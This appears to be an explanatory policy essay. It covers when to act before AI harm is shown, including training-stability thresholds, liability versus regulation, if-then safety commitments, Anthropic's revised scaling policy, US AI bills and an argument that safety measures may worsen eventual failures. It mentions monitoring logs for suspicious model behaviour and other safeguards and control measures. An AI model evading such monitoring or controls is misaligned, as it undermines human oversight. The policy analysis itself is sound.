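Some interventions are so mild that a wide range of thresholds works. Musec, the method that Liu, Wang and Luo propose, is an example. Muon's equal-sized updates enlarge the weak directions, so Musec leaves small singular values nearly unchanged and limits only the large ones. The practical version replaces each value w with

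Dw/√(w² + D²),

where D is the threshold. With D = 0.25, a value of 0.02 stays at about 0.02, while a value of 2 becomes 0.248.

Liu and colleagues varied the threshold D from 0.05 to 1.0 in the model with 613 million weights. At learning rates of 0.1 and 0.2, every value led to a similar final loss. At 0.5, the highest rate in this test, training was smooth with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.25, but the loss spiked late in the run with 0.75 and 1.0. All the runs at 0.5 still converged, whereas Muon diverged at that rate both with and without QK-Clip.

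The cost rule may explain why the range is so wide. Limiting a harmless singular value has little downside, so C and the cut-off are both close to zero. Rolling back a run or withdrawing a model has a much larger downside, so the threshold for either needs correspondingly better evidence. The sweep also shows the danger of choosing a threshold under easy conditions. A developer who tested only the two lower learning rates would have had no reason to prefer 0.05 to 1.0.

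## When should developers and governments act before harm has been shown?

Delaying or withdrawing a model has far greater downsides than limiting a singular value, so developers and governments want good evidence first. The most convincing evidence is harm that has already happened, but by then it is too late to prevent that harm.

### Rules beforehand and liability afterwards

Economists call regulation "ex ante" and liability "ex post." Under regulation, an authority sets rules that a company must follow before any accident happens. Under liability, the company makes its own decisions but must pay for the harm it causes. A court orders payment only after a failure, but the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to prevent one.

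*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Liability has the advantage when companies understand the risk better than regulators do. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when its victims might never sue. The fourth factor, administrative cost, often favours liability, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors also check companies that would never have had one.

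Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, has a 2% chance of happening, and could be prevented for $600,000. The expected harm is $2 million, so prevention is worthwhile. But a company with assets of $20 million cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $400,000 and it saves money by doing nothing. If victims sue only half the time, its expected loss falls to $200,000. A regulator could require the precaution, but if it cannot tell this company from a second one whose chance of an accident is 0.2%, the rule makes the second company spend $600,000 to avoid $200,000 of expected harm.

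*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. A modest rule can set a minimum level of care for companies that the threat of a lawsuit would not deter, and liability can give the riskiest companies a reason to do more. Shavell also thought that societies were broadly right to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

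### Naming the trigger in advance

A rule meant to prevent accidents needs a trigger that comes before them. Since 2023, AI developers have experimented with if-then commitments, which a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer explains. The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, called a tripwire, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. In the terms used for training runs, this is triggered prevention, because a test result, rather than an accident, sets off the response.

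The primer's main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to deploy it so that even a determined user reliably fails to get this advice, and store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not do both should not even keep the model.

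People who disagree about when such models will arrive can still agree on the commitment, because it requires safeguards soon if the models arrive soon, and little beyond the cost of testing if they never arrive.

It is hard to find out whether a model has crossed the tripwire. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but this would be too dangerous to run. Researchers can substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive. Most developers therefore used written questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but passing doesn't show that a model is close. Testers can also underestimate a model if they don't prompt it well, or overestimate it if it has memorised similar questions.

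A developer can allow for these errors by leaving a buffer and acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. This gives more lead time but causes more false alarms, the same trade-off as in Borquez's enlarged doomed set.

The companies worded their triggers differently. In 2024, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four risk categories. It would not deploy a model that still rated high after safeguards, or continue developing one that still rated critical. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" but decided case by case which safeguards each level required. Both companies have since revised their frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, 11 others have followed, and the frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

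### How Anthropic's commitment changed

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed the if-then pattern closely. It allowed the company to deploy or store a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. That month, Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including the classifiers described earlier.

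When Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, it admitted that fixed capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were ambiguous too. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish, so the studies cannot give timely warning about them.

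Anthropic added safeguards despite the uncertain result. That worked for measures it could take on its own, but the uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. It also feared that some safeguards for later, more capable models would be impossible without collective action.

In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if its competitors don't. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as dropping a pledge to pause. One executive justified the change by saying that a unilateral commitment makes little sense if competitors are racing ahead.

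Critics and defenders disagree about how firm the old commitment was. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. If Karnofsky is right, the earlier trigger was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could change it.

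Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, still promises delays in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own match theirs. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. Whether it must wait therefore depends on its competitors as well as its model, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

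### A threshold met by expectation

The policy calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. This happens if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also happens if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to speed up progress even more. Twice as fast means two years of normal progress in one, so if a normal year makes training nine times as effective, a year at the doubled pace has to make it 81 times as effective.

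No single test can show whether AI has crossed the threshold for automated R&D. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic's models already scored near the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In July it revised its definition of the threshold again and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic decided that steady overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if other factors were slowing research and progress would have been much slower without AI.

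*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows what happened next through the company's securities filings. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 9, it published an assessment that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

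These statements are compatible, because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed. If Anthropic waited to observe one, it would act late, since the research behind a new model is finished before anyone can measure the model. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

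The observed data were not decisive either. According to Zinner, figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just below the threshold of two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's own estimate as roughly twice the earlier rate of progress, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. With a range that wide, a difference of 0.03 is meaningless. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that July's models had not crossed the threshold.

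Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects. The policy lists what the company plans to do at this threshold, such as keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what having met the threshold implies.

### Four proposals in the United States

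A company that sets its own trigger for action can also change it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations asked for binding government standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits, because voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow.

Members of Congress have since put forward three stronger bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. In October, *Politico* published a fourth proposal, which Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. None of the four had become law by early December 2026.

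| Proposal | Main trigger or obligation | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Every advanced model needs approval | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others | During development, and after harm |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | Evaluations, with power to block a dangerous model but no binding federal safety standards | When an evaluation finds danger |
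| Anthropic's draft | The government shows a court that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | After the court agrees |

The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to Shavell's advice to combine safety regulation with liability. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time in a field where Anthropic found that laboratory studies of a few models were out of date by the time they were finished.

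The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a model passes the quick biology tests, but nobody knows whether it would really help a novice make a weapon. Under a licensing system, the developer can't release the model until the regulator is satisfied, whereas under the court test the developer can sell it because the government can't prove an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's experience suggests that such unclear results are common, so this default may matter more than the exact wording of any capability threshold.

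A licensing requirement delays every advanced model, including the harmless ones, and requires a regulator who knows enough to judge them. The court test delays few models, but the government must show that harm is very likely to happen soon. If the probability needed to justify acting falls as the possible harm grows, a 1% chance of a great enough catastrophe would justify a delay, yet a government lawyer would struggle to argue that such an unlikely harm is imminent. A court case also takes time, and if the developer publishes the model's weights before the ruling, nobody can recall them.

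Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and could prevent stronger regulation later. Hashim and colleagues write that the Trump administration already operates something like an approval system, which the MONITOR Act would put into law. The three bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

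The US government is introducing some requirements without a new law. For example, a White House group called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Could safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

The case for acting early assumes that safety measures reduce harm. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present an argument that these measures may increase it. They imagine a climber, four feet above the ground and certain to fall, who asks for chalk that would help her climb higher but could not prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk would turn a fall that breaks a few bones into one that may kill her.

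The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point. The philosophers suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

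It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. The philosophers exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments because a clean scalpel does not become more dangerous over time.

Suppose, for example, that AI gains one unit of power a month, the first failure does damage equal to the AI's power at that time, and the chance of failure is 10% a month. On average, the failure comes after 10 months and does 10 units of damage. A safety measure that halves the monthly chance of failure doubles both figures to 20. If damage instead equals the square of power, the measure raises the expected damage from 190 units to 780.

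But suppose the danger lasts only 12 months, because researchers find a permanent solution or governments stop the development of more powerful systems. In the first version of the example, the expected damage is 3.8 units without the measure and 2.7 with it, because the measure raises the chance of getting through the year without a failure from 28% to 54%. The measure breaks even if the danger lasts about two years and does net harm if it lasts longer. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the first premise, that failure is certain sooner or later.

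Cappelen and colleagues call people who deny this premise optimists, and doubt that safety can improve fast enough. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, that near-perfect reliability is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful. These points make failure more likely but not certain. If the monthly chance of failure starts at 10% and halves every month, it never reaches zero, yet the chance of never failing is about 81%. The argument works only if the risk cannot fall below some minimum and the danger continues indefinitely. Cappelen and colleagues expect human fallibility to keep the risk above such a minimum, but they don't estimate what it is.

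Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doesn't discuss this argument, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he objects to a related view, that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the choices of developers and governments change the odds. His objection counts against fatalism, but it doesn't show that the odds can be made low enough.

Others might accept that a failure will come and try to limit the damage, as a net under a climber would. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the damage becomes harder to contain as AI grows more powerful, and that nobody can reverse deaths. They also think mitigation could postpone the failure until AI is more dangerous. They concede that some measures both help prevent a failure and reduce its harm. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber up, and she could also grab them if she fell, so a fall from higher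 up might do less harm.

Another reply is that the severity of the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist will attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly but lowers the total from 432,000 deaths to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that the village should be saved but doubt that AI is similar, because an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one, while an apparently safe technology might attract money and reach the dangerous stage sooner. They leave the net effect open.

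The third premise is also false of some measures. A regulator that refuses to license a more powerful model limits the damage a failure could do, and so does a developer that filters dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on certain research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Their argument therefore does not support doing nothing, and applies mainly to safeguards that allow more powerful systems into use.

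Under an if-then commitment, a developer holds back a more capable model until safeguards are in place. The developer may then release it, and the safeguards have to work on a model whose failures would do more damage.
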